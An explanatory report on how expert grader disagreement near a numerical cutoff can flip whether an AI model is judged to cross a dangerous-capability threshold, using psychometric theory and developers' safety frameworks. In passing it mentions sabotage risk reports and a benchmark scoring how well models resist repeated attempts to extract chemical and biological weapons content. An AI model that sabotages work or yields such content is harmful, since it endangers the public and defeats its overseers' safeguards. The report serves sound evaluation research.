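# How grader noise near a cutoff flips AI capability threshold verdicts

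## Capability thresholds, expert graders and the verdict

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model becomes dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. Several AI developers publish such thresholds in their safety frameworks, covering dangers such as help with making biological weapons and the automation of AI research. A developer tests each new model and decides whether it has reached the threshold. The verdict is either yes or no, and a yes creates obligations for the developer.

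Much of the evidence on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold comes from human experts, who grade work that the model has produced or helped people produce. Experts often give the same work different grades. This does little harm when the result is far from the threshold, since any competent panel would reach the same verdict. But near the threshold, two equally good panels can reach opposite verdicts on the same work.

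### What a yes obliges a developer to do

The yes-or-no finding is the verdict, and a yes is a trigger. What follows from a trigger differs from company to company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and answers, access controls and measures against theft of the model. At CB-2, it promises protections at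 least as strong over a wider range of uses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these promises hold whatever competitors do. The policy's more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry do not bind Anthropic on its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets capability thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it has no plans to release it. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

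Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

At all three companies, insiders make the decision. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside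 accountability. Developers don't always wait for a model to cross a threshold before adding protections. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5 while judging that the model fell short of CB-2.

### From a capability to a verdict

A capability threshold in a framework is a written description, so the developer needs a numerical cutoff to compare a score with it. Suppose the threshold is significant help to people with basic training. The developer recruits volunteers with that training, gives them the model and sets them a written task. Experts mark the answers, and the developer averages the marks into a panel score out of 100. It has decided beforehand that a score of 60, the cutoff, will stand in for the threshold. The panel score is 61, so the verdict is that the model has reached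 the threshold.

Any step can go wrong. A written task may have little to do with what an attacker would need in practice, or 60 may be the wrong cutoff. Whether a test measures the danger at all is a large question with its own literature. What follows assumes that it does and examines the grading and the comparison with the cutoff, which can produce a wrong verdict even when the test and the cutoff are perfect.

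One objection is that real developers do not decide by comparing a single score with a cutoff. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its staff weigh many results together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest models, says the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are mostly good.

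The objection is correct about the procedure, but grader noise can still flip the verdict. Any yes-or-no verdict implies a cutoff, and an unlucky set of marks can push a model across an unwritten cutoff as easily as a written one. An unwritten cutoff can also move between assessments, and outsiders cannot work out how close a model came to it.

### What the experts are asked to mark

Grading comes in three main formats, and each turns judgment into a different kind of number.

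In one type of evaluation, participants do a task with the model's help and experts score the result against a rubric, a list of qualities or required points with marks attached. Anthropic's exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was of this general type. Teams submitted reports, and graders scored them on feasibility out of 10 and on a composite of several qualities. A rubric breaks one big judgment into smaller ones, which gives graders less room to differ, but two experts can still read the same paragraph and disagree about whether it earns the point.

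Scenario ratings depend more on the individual grader. An expert works through a scenario with the model, probing it for dangerous knowledge and sound planning, and then rates how much help it gave. Each expert may give only one overall rating per scenario, so there is less to average, and a "3" can mean different things to different people. Panels can also be very small. Two experts did the chemical part of this work on Claude Mythos Preview, the model covered by Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026).

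Developers can survey their staff about capabilities that no practical exam can test. For example, one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for models to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. A developer can ask its own researchers, who use the model every day, whether it could do a colleague's job, and count the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

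The Mythos 5.2 exercise included survey questions for participants rather than staff. In one scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. With 16 respondents, one changed answer moves the result by more than six percentage points.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A rule-out cutoff is a score below which the developer takes the dangerous capability to be absent. It usually belongs to a fairly easy test, because a model that fails the basics is unlikely to manage the real task. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the capability is present, since many harmless models might pass too. A rule-in cutoff is a score above which the developer takes the capability to be present, and it belongs to a harder test, close to the real task. A model that fails this test might still give someone serious help, so failing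 is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

Suppose a scale has a rule-out cutoff of 40 and a rule-in cutoff of 75. A score of 30 rules out the capability, and a score of 80 rules it in. A score of 55 does neither, so the developer has to run more tests or decide whether to treat the model as having the capability.

The same marking error has different effects at the two cutoffs. If marks are two points too low, a model near the rule-out cutoff can be cleared when it should have gone on to further testing. A model near the rule-in cutoff can be left undecided when it should have been judged to have the capability.

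Recent models are more often hard to place on either side of a threshold. In the same February statement, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic responded by no longer relying on the verdict alone. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

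### How much now rests on graders

Automated tests, which a computer marks against fixed answers, avoid the problem of disagreeing experts, but they can become "saturated". Once models score near the top, or above the level the designers chose as a warning sign, the test can no longer rule anything out. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic called one of its tests saturated and inconclusive. It concluded that the model had reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2.

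Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2, but they thought the finding depended far too heavily on slow, subjective assessments by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three on the chemical side. They could find no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers.

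One of the reviewers' complaints concerned an automated test. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a fixed allowance of text to work with. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. If they are right, the model's score understates what it can do, and adding graders would not reveal this. Faults in the test like this one therefore need to be treated separately from errors in marking.

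By November, Anthropic had again found that CB-2 was not met, this time for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz agreed. The expert scores he quotes from the model's system card had mostly gone up. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

Mowshowitz fairly complains that nobody outside knows what higher number would have produced a trigger, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust the result. A panel that marked feasibility one point too harshly would have changed the verdict if the line were at 4, but not if it were at 8. Similarly, without knowing how much estimates vary from panel to panel, a reader cannot tell how much of the rise from 8.4 to 15 days came from the model and how much from the graders.

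### The true score and the error around it

Measurement theory offers a simple way to think about this, which began in educational and psychological testing. It treats any score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The observed score is the score a panel gives a system. The true score is the average the system would get if endlessly many equally good panels graded it, so that lenient and harsh panels cancel out. No one can do this in practice, so the true score can't be measured directly. The error is the observed score minus the true score. It can be positive or negative, and it averages zero over all possible panels. A true score can still misrepresent how dangerous a system is, because even a bad test has true scores.

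The usual measure of how large the error tends to be is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If five panels grade the same work and give it 44, 48, 50, 52 and 56, the average is 50 and the distances from it are −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6. Squaring them removes the minus signs and gives 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36, which average 16. The standard deviation is the square root of 16, which is 4. (With only five panels, a statistician would divide the sum of the squares by four instead of five, which gives about 4.5. With many panels the difference vanishes.) The panel error is the standard deviation of a panel's score around the true score. Psychometricians, who study mental and educational testing, call it the standard error of measurement.

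When many small, independent influences add up, the results tend to follow a normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape with most cases near the middle. About 68 percent of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average, about 95 percent within two and 99.7 percent within three. If a model has a true score of 50 and the panel error is 4, about two panels in three would score it between 46 and 54, and roughly one in six would score it above 54.

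The curve is an approximation. It assumes "many small influences", but there are only three experts, and a scale that stops at 10 cuts off the curve's tail for work near the top. It is still a reasonable place to start, because anyone can use it to calculate the chance that grader noise flips the verdict.

### Two ways to be wrong

With a true score and a cutoff in hand, a wrong verdict has an exact meaning. There are four possible outcomes:

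| | Panel score at or above the cutoff (trigger) | Panel score below the cutoff (no trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| **True score at or above the cutoff** | Correct trigger | Missed crossing |
| **True score below the cutoff** | False alarm | Correct finding of no crossing |

A false alarm puts unnecessary restrictions on a model, which burdens the developer and legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the filters block. A missed crossing means the developer releases a model without the safeguards its own framework calls for.

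A false alarm or a missed crossing happens only when the panel's error is large enough to cover the distance between the true score and the cutoff, and is in the direction of the cutoff. If the cutoff is 60, a model with a true score of 57 sets off a false alarm only if the panel scores it at least 3 points too high. A model with a true score of 62 is missed only if the panel scores it more than 2 points too low. With a panel error of 4, mistakes of that size are common. A model with a true score of 30 would set off a false alarm only with an error of at least 30 points, seven and a half times the panel error, which for practical purposes never happens.

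## Where a panel's measurement error comes from and how large it is

Whether 4 points is a realistic panel error on a 100-point scale depends on how much experts differ from one another and how the developer arranges the marking. The number of experts matters much more than how much work each one marks.

### What goes into one grader's marks

Suppose every qualified expert in the world marked the same three reports, and the average marks were 50, 60 and 70. One of these experts gave 44, 57 and 61, which are 6, 3 and 9 points below the averages. She tends to mark about 6 points low, and this steady tendency is her severity. Adding 6 points to each of her marks gives 50, 63 and 67, which still differ from the averages by 0, +3 and −3. Statisticians call these remaining differences the residual. They come partly from her disagreements with other experts about particular reports. Perhaps she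 likes the method used in the second report and distrusts an assumption in the third. The residual also includes simple marking mistakes.

A grader's marks also vary from day to day. The same expert might mark 3 points lower at the end of a long week. If she marks everything in one sitting, her mood that day shifts all her marks together, which looks exactly like severity. The only way to tell the two apart is to have her mark the same work again on another day. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn that an estimate from a single occasion can omit this source of error and make the scores look more reliable than they are.

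### From one grader to a panel

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, splits measurement error by source and works out how much of each source survives averaging. It uses variances, which are standard deviations squared, because the variances of independent errors add up and their standard deviations do not. If every grader on a panel marks every piece of work, then:

error variance = severity variance / graders + residual variance / (graders × pieces of work)

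The panel error is the square root of the error variance.

A grader's severity adds the same error to every mark she gives. Only other graders can offset it, so the formula divides severity variance by the number of graders alone. A residual is specific to one grader and one piece of work. Three graders marking ten pieces produce thirty residuals, some positive and some negative, which largely cancel in the average.

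Take a 100-point scale on which severities have a standard deviation of 6 and residuals a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 36 and 100. For three graders and ten pieces, the error variance is 36/3 + 100/30, or about 15.3, and the panel error is about 3.9. Other panels compare as follows:

| Graders | Pieces of work | Variance from severity | Variance from residuals | Panel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
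| 1 | 10 | 36 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

With three graders, marking a hundred pieces instead of ten takes ten times the effort but lowers the panel error only from 3.9 to 3.5. Marking more pieces could never lower it much further, because the variance of 12 from grader severity would remain. If twelve graders mark ten pieces, the panel error is 2.0, and they give only 120 marks in total, compared with the 300 that three graders give on a hundred pieces.

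A developer could reduce the error further by dividing the marking among more experts. If thirty experts each marked one of the ten pieces, so that every piece still got three marks, the panel error would be 2.1, compared with 3.9 when three experts each mark all ten. However, thirty experts on novel chemical weapons may be hard to find.

Spreading the work over several days reduces the error less. Suppose 9 of the 36 points of severity variance come from the grader's mood on the day. If the three graders each mark over three days instead of one, the panel error falls from 3.9 to about 3.7.

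Lee and Harris give the general version of the theory, which has seven components of variance, for people who answer several writing prompts marked by several graders. For a single system and a fixed set of work, only the components that involve graders count as error, and they combine into the two terms above. Severity here therefore includes a grader's general strictness and any leaning for or against the system.

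Lee and Harris stress that measurement error has no meaning until someone says what would count as repeating the measurement, and the theory leaves that choice to the person using it. When the question is how dangerous a model is, the relevant repeat uses a new panel of equally good experts, because the danger does not depend on whom the developer hired. The experts' severity then counts in full toward the error. A developer that always hires the same three experts could instead define a repeat as another round with those three, which would remove their severities from the error and leave a panel error of at most 1.8 in the example. That definition is reasonable if the developer wants to know whether the same experts would agree with their own earlier scores.

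### Participants are a separate source of variation

When volunteers produce the work that graders mark, differences in the volunteers' skill and persistence also affect the average score. This variation is not grader error, and hiring more graders does not reduce it.

Suppose ten volunteers each write one report, and the true scores of their reports have a standard deviation of 15. Their average then has a standard error of 15/√10, about 4.7, before any grading error. Adding the variance from a three-grader panel's error of 3.9 raises the total to about 6.2. Using twelve graders instead of three would reduce it only to 5.1.

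The two sources also need separate treatment because the usual error bar, which researchers generally calculate from the spread of participants' scores, doesn't include grader severity at all. If the same three graders mark everyone and are all a bit harsh, every score drops by the same amount and the spread doesn't change. With a thousand volunteers in the example, the usual error bar would shrink to 0.5 points, but the real error would still be about 3.5 points, nearly all of it from the three graders.

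### How far apart experts are in practice

The figures of 6 and 10 are hypothetical, but published studies have had experts mark the same work independently. The closest of these to a dangerous-capability assessment is *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which describes a framework for measuring how far a language model could help a non-expert misuse chemistry and biology. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, does most of the scoring. To check it, three experts in chemical and biological safety each scored fifty conversations for defence, meaning how well a model held out against repeated attempts to extract dangerous content. They also scored fifty answers for harm, meaning how usable the dangerous content was. Both scales ran from 0 to 100, and the score sheets omitted the model's name and the judge's score.

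The experts averaged 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 on defence, where a higher score is safer, and 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 on harm, where a higher score is more dangerous. One expert was consistently stricter, scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for harm.

Now imagine a rule that a model's defences are adequate if they score at least 60. The three experts together average 58.7 on defence, so the verdict is that the defences are inadequate. Drop the strictest expert and the average becomes 62.5, which passes. Dropping either of the others leaves it at about 57. The verdict depends entirely on whether one particular person was on the panel. (The fifty conversations were a calibration sample, not an assessment of one model, so this shows only how the arithmetic behaves.)

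The strict expert's low marks would make a model look more dangerous on the defence scale but less dangerous on the harm scale, so a developer can't assume that a strict marker is a cautious one.

These averages give a standard deviation for severity of 6.5 points for defence and 5.1 for harm, on either side of the assumed 6. With fifty items per expert, residuals have little effect on the averages, so nearly all of the gap between them is due to severity.

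Psychiatrists differ by a similar amount. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. After spending 90 minutes going through the rubric together and practising on examples, the psychiatrists rated each answer on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, which have a standard deviation of about 7 points when converted to a 100-point scale.

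The psychiatrists differed much more on single qualities than in their overall averages. On boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its own limits, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and the strictest 2.13, although both had read the same rubric. The strictest gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, and explained in interviews afterwards that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing someone.

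Jafari and colleagues conclude that this sort of disagreement isn't noise and that averaging it produces a midpoint matching nobody's clinical judgment. They have a point about what the average means. But hiring three other psychiatrists would move a three-person average just as far whether the differences come from carelessness or from a considered philosophy. If anything, considered differences are worse for a small panel, because graders can't remove them by concentrating harder. A better rubric might remove some of them. For example, one added line saying whether an explicit reminder is necessary would probably have closed much of the gap on boundaries.

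In the same study, the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention disorders, so the most serious material was also among the hardest to agree on. Disagreement also varied by chatbot, with GPT-5's answers dividing the psychiatrists on boundaries more than any other model's. Panel error measured on last year's model may therefore be wrong for this year's.

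Exams provide much larger samples, though on easier material. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a computer-vision exam in which two people independently marked each of 570 scripts against a rubric. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, or about 7.5 percent. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the average difference was close to 8 percent. If graders' errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the first figure implies that one grader's total has an error of about 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. The average of three such graders would have an error of about 3.8 points.

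A panel error of 4 is therefore a sensible working figure for three experts and about ten pieces of work, though it is not a measurement of any developer's panel. A standard deviation estimated from only three people is very rough. Assuming a normal distribution, its 95 percent interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Panels also differ from each other. In the computer-vision exam, which used ten fixed pairs of graders, the two graders in one pair differed by 0.85 marks on average, while those in another differed by 3.55. The exam graders were also marking code with a reference solution beside them. I expect the error to be larger for experts judging whether a plan for a novel weapon would work, because they have no answer key.

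### Why high reliability does not protect the verdict

Published evaluations seldom give a panel error. They usually give a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

The reliability coefficient depends on how varied the material is as well as on how well the graders mark, so a value near 1 can be falsely reassuring. The panel of three has an error variance of 15.3. If it scores systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the reliability is 400/415.3, or 0.96. If it scores a group of similar systems with a standard deviation of 4, the reliability is about 0.51. The graders make the same errors in both cases, so a model three points from the cutoff is equally likely to get the wrong verdict.

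Agreement on ranking helps even less. Suppose three models have true scores of 40, 57 and 75, and a lenient panel gives them 45, 62 and 80. The panel has ranked them perfectly, but if the cutoff is 60, it has also raised a false alarm for the middle one. Lee and Harris distinguish relative error, which affects comparisons between those tested, from absolute error, which affects comparisons with a fixed standard. Severity that applies equally to everyone adds only absolute error, which is the relevant kind for capability thresholds because they are fixed standards.

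The FUSE experts, for example, had intraclass correlations of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, which most researchers would call excellent reliability. This version of the coefficient counts differences in severity as error, yet the strictest expert averaged 11.7 points below the most lenient on defence. The coefficient was still high because the conversations varied so much, from steady refusal to full disclosure. To produce a coefficient of 0.91 despite that difference in severity, the conversations' true scores must have had a standard deviation of at least 21 points. A gap of about 12 points between graders has little effect on the coefficient when scores vary that widely, but it matters a great deal when a score is compared with a cutoff of 60.

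A reliability coefficient can also make graders look worse than they are. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems produced better plans for a lung-cancer study with access to a package of research instructions. Two experts rated all 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced each one. Reliability was −0.15 for a single rating and −0.36 for the average of the two experts' ratings.

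A share of variation can't be negative, but the calculation can still give a negative estimate. It estimates the true differences between outputs by taking the observed differences and subtracting what disagreement alone would produce. When the outputs are all about equally good, the result can fall below zero, especially in a small sample. We can then learn almost nothing from the coefficient about the size of the graders' errors, except that they were large compared with the differences between outputs.

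The two experts in the medical study differed by 0.67 points on average, about 11 percent of the distance from 1 to 7. That is close to the gap between the strictest and most lenient FUSE experts, whose reliability was 0.91. But the medical outputs with the instruction package scored only 0.39 points higher than the others, less than the typical disagreement between the two experts. Yao and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reason for a larger study and not as evidence that the package works.

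The medical study is the better guide near a cutoff because the models that matter there resemble each other, as successive versions from one developer often do. Graders who can easily tell a hopeless plan from an excellent one may be unable to tell a 57 from a 62. Developers that publish a reliability coefficient should also publish the panel error, in points on the scale used for the verdict. Publishing each grader's average would be almost as useful, since readers could then see how far apart the graders were.

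### Errors that graders share

The panel formula assumes that graders err independently, but often they don't. They may have trained in the same laboratories, read the same briefing or talked to each other before marking. An error they share affects every mark on every piece, so averaging more marks doesn't reduce it.

Suppose 9 of the 36 points of severity variance come from something the whole panel shares, such as a briefing that emphasized how hard the laboratory work is. Twelve graders marking ten pieces then have a panel error of 3.5 instead of 2.0, and adding more graders could not bring it below 3.

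Graders often discuss their disagreements to resolve them, but discussion can turn individual errors into shared ones. Some evidence for this comes from the Angoff method, which sets a pass mark from judges' estimates of what proportion of barely competent candidates would answer each question correctly. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites earlier research in which judges discussed their estimates as a group without seeing any test results. The discussion brought their estimates closer to each other but not to the proportions of candidates who actually answered correctly, so the smaller spread did not mean the panel had become more accurate.

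A developer can still have good reason to let graders talk, since one grader may have noticed a fatal flaw that the others missed. It is sensible to collect independent marks before they talk, because only independent marks show how much the graders differ.

An AI judge is an extreme case of shared error because it is still one grader, even if it marks thousands of pieces. In FUSE, the AI judge averaged 82.5 on the defence conversations, 23.8 points above the three experts, and 60.4 on the harm answers, 18.4 points above them. With a cutoff of 60 on the harm scale, the judge's average would produce a trigger, while the experts' average of 42 would fall 18 points short. Running the same judge again would mostly repeat the error. Subtracting a fixed number wouldn't fix it either, because the gap varied from item to item.

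The published error bars leave out the judge's error. Jin and colleagues calculated 95 percent intervals for the models' defence scores by repeatedly resampling the test scenarios, and got margins between 0.3 and 2.6 points. These are reasonable figures for the effect of choosing different scenarios, but the judge's error was around ten times as large as the widest of them. Jin and colleagues recognise the problem and use the judge only to rank models.

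A judge's bias can also distort the ranking of models. GPT-4o-mini scored the harm answers of models from its own GPT family 7.9 points above the average of five other AI judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. This bias towards a particular system is the part of severity that does not cancel when one judge compares several models. Using judges from several families would reduce it, though they might all be too generous in the same way.

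Some errors are common to everyone qualified to sit on a panel. If a whole field underestimates how much a model can help a novice through practical difficulties, averaging over endlessly many panels would not remove the error, so it is part of the true score. Adding more experts of the same sort makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. Finding the error takes a different kind of evidence, such as testing whether novices with the model succeed at a harmless task of similar difficulty.

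### The expert ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1

The ratings that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 have all of these difficulties. Experts worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help, or "uplift", from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches a 3, while the third gave it a 0.

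The three chemistry ratings average 2. Dropping the third chemist raises the average to 3, and dropping either of the others lowers it to 1.5. The ratings' standard deviation is about 1.7, which would make the standard error of the average about 1 point on a scale 4 points long. That would be equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point scale, several times the working figure of 4.

Severity may not explain all of this difference, because each expert rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model. The third chemist may be a harsh marker, but may also have chosen a harder scenario or had less luck getting good answers. With only one rating per scenario, we can't separate variation among graders from variation among participants. If the low rating came from poor prompting, it would be weak evidence of what a more skilful user could get out of the model.

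Anthropic's finding that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, rests on more than the average of these three numbers. Anthropic also cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that take expertise to catch. No expert in its tests has yet given any model a 4, and adding or removing one harsh chemist would not change that.

Some of Anthropic's comparisons between models are more reliable than the ratings themselves. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. A biologist who always marks low does so for both models, so severity largely cancels out in the comparison. This helps show whether a model has improved on its predecessor, but not how far either model is from a fixed threshold.

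Anthropic used a better grading design in a separate exercise, where the same graders marked all five teams' plans to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of general biologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With five teams, chance differences between participants could easily explain a small gap in either direction, even with careful grading.

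*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, urged Anthropic to recruit more experts. Using twelve chemists instead of three would halve the standard error of the average if they worked independently. To learn how much of the remaining error came from the graders, Anthropic would also need several of them to mark the same transcripts.

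## The chance of a wrong verdict at each distance from the cutoff

The chance of a wrong verdict depends on how far the true score is from the cutoff, measured in panel errors, so a smaller panel error helps a developer a great deal if its model is close to the cutoff and hardly at all if it is far away.

### From distance to probability

Suppose the cutoff is 70, the panel error is 4 and a model's true score is 68, so the correct verdict is that the model has not reached the cutoff. A panel raises a false alarm if it marks the model at least 2 points too high, which is half a panel error. On a normal curve, about 31 percent of cases lie more than half a standard deviation above the average, so about that share of panels would raise a false alarm.

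The same reasoning works for any true score. A panel produces a trigger when its error is at least the cutoff minus the true score. Dividing by the panel error turns this distance into standard deviations, and because the normal curve is symmetrical, the result is:

P(trigger) = Φ((true score − cutoff) / panel error)

Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal curve. Φ(x) is the share of cases that fall below a point x standard deviations above the average, which any spreadsheet can calculate. In the example, (68 − 70)/4 is −0.5, and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. For a true score of 72, Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so 69 percent of panels would correctly produce a trigger and 31 percent would miss the crossing.

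| Distance from the cutoff, in panel errors | True scores at that distance (cutoff 70, panel error 4) | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68 or 72 | 31% |
| 1 | 66 or 74 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 64 or 76 | 7% |
| 2 | 62 or 78 | 2% |

Cheng, Liu and Behrens (2014) proved in *Standard Error of Ability Estimates and the Classification Accuracy and Consistency* that a smaller error makes yes-or-no decisions more accurate. For a model with a true score of 68, cutting the panel's error from 4 to 2 lowers the chance of a false alarm from 31 to 16 percent. But a model exactly at the cutoff has a 50 percent chance of a wrong verdict no matter how small the panel's error is.

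Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007), in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, compare a decision this close to the cutoff to flipping a fair coin. Their "unreliability interval" is the range of true scores where the chance of a correct decision falls below a chosen level. If a developer wants to be right at least 90 percent of the time, the interval extends 1.28 panel errors on either side of the cutoff, from about 65 to 75 in the example.

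The table shows how often panels would reach the wrong verdict if a model's true score were 68. A developer never knows the true score, and estimating it from a panel's score of 68 is a different problem.

### Two panels can agree and both be wrong

Psychometricians distinguish the accuracy of a decision from its consistency. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (Lee, 2008) defines accuracy as agreement between the decision and the truth, and consistency as agreement between decisions from two repeats of the same measurement.

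If two independent panels each have a chance p of producing a trigger, the chance that the first does and the second doesn't is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the panels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50 percent when the true score is at the cutoff, 43 percent when it is half a panel error away, 27 percent at one panel error and 4 percent at two. If a second panel overturns the first one's verdict on a model with a true score of 68, that doesn't suggest either panel was incompetent.

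Two panels can agree on a wrong verdict. With a true score of 68, they agree 57 percent of the time, and in about one in six of those agreements, both give a false alarm. In the other 43 percent of cases, they disagree, so one panel is wrong.

Errors that the panels share make agreement even less informative. If the developer gives both panels the same briefing and it raises their scores by 6 points, the scores centre on 74 instead of 68. The panels now agree more often, 73 percent of the time, but 97 percent of their agreements are false alarms. An outsider who saw only the two matching verdicts would take the match as a sign that they were correct.

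A developer that pays for two panels can do better by averaging their scores than by comparing their verdicts. If the panels are independent, the average has an error of 2.8 instead of 4, which lowers the chance of a false alarm at 68 from 31 to 24 percent.

### Error rates for a whole population

Exam boards instead ask what share of all their candidates get the wrong result. They could measure consistency directly if everyone sat the exam twice, but this rarely happens, so psychometricians have found ways to estimate both accuracy and consistency from one sitting.

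In *Expected Classification Accuracy*, Rudner (2005) uses the normal curve to calculate the chance of each result at each true score. He multiplies each chance by the share of candidates expected to have that true score and adds up the products. For a ten-question reading test in Maryland with five score bands, he estimated that 81 percent of pupils would be placed in the right band. Halving the errors would raise this to 91 percent. The testing agency recognised that individual scores weren't accurate enough and reported only group results.

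Livingston and Lewis (1995), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*, devised a method for tests with more complicated marking, which Lee (2005) explains in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*. The method replaces the real test with an imaginary one made up only of right-or-wrong questions. The number of questions depends partly on the real test's reliability. The method then fits a flexible curve to the candidates' true scores and calculates how many candidates the imaginary test would put on the wrong side of the cutoff.

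Accuracy is usually higher than consistency, because two noisy results have more chances to differ from each other than one noisy result has to differ from the truth. For a pass-or-fail mathematics test taken by 500 students, Lee estimated that about 91 percent got the correct result and about 88 percent would get the same result twice.

To use these methods, we need to know how many candidates are close to the cutoff. Suppose the true scores of a population of AI models follow a normal curve centred on the cutoff, and the panel error is 4. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20, about 6 percent of verdicts will be wrong. If the standard deviation is 4, as it might be for successive versions of one model, 25 percent will be wrong.

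A developer that has run the same test on a handful of models can't tell which of these populations it has. The curve in Livingston and Lewis's method has four adjustable parameters, which may be as many as the developer has models. The models also aren't a random sample. Developers build each one to be more capable than the last, so earlier models' scores are of little use in predicting how close the next one will be to the cutoff. Adding other companies' models wouldn't help much, since those companies use different tests and graders.

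Lee also describes a method that needs no population. It calculates each candidate's chance of a consistent result separately, so it could be applied to a single AI model. But it treats the candidate's observed score as the true score. If a model scored 71 against a cutoff of 70, the calculation would assume that its true score was above the cutoff and that the verdict was therefore correct. The method also accounts for chance in which questions appear on the test, but not for differences between graders.

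So a developer can't honestly publish an overall error rate for its verdicts, but it can publish the chance of a wrong verdict at each distance from the cutoff.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that scores can take any value, that the panel error is the same across the scale, and that errors follow a normal curve. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real panels.

Graders often give only whole marks, which moves the effective cutoff. The pass mark in the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians is 41, but McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, point out that 40.5 better describes the cutoff, since a 40 fails and a 41 passes.

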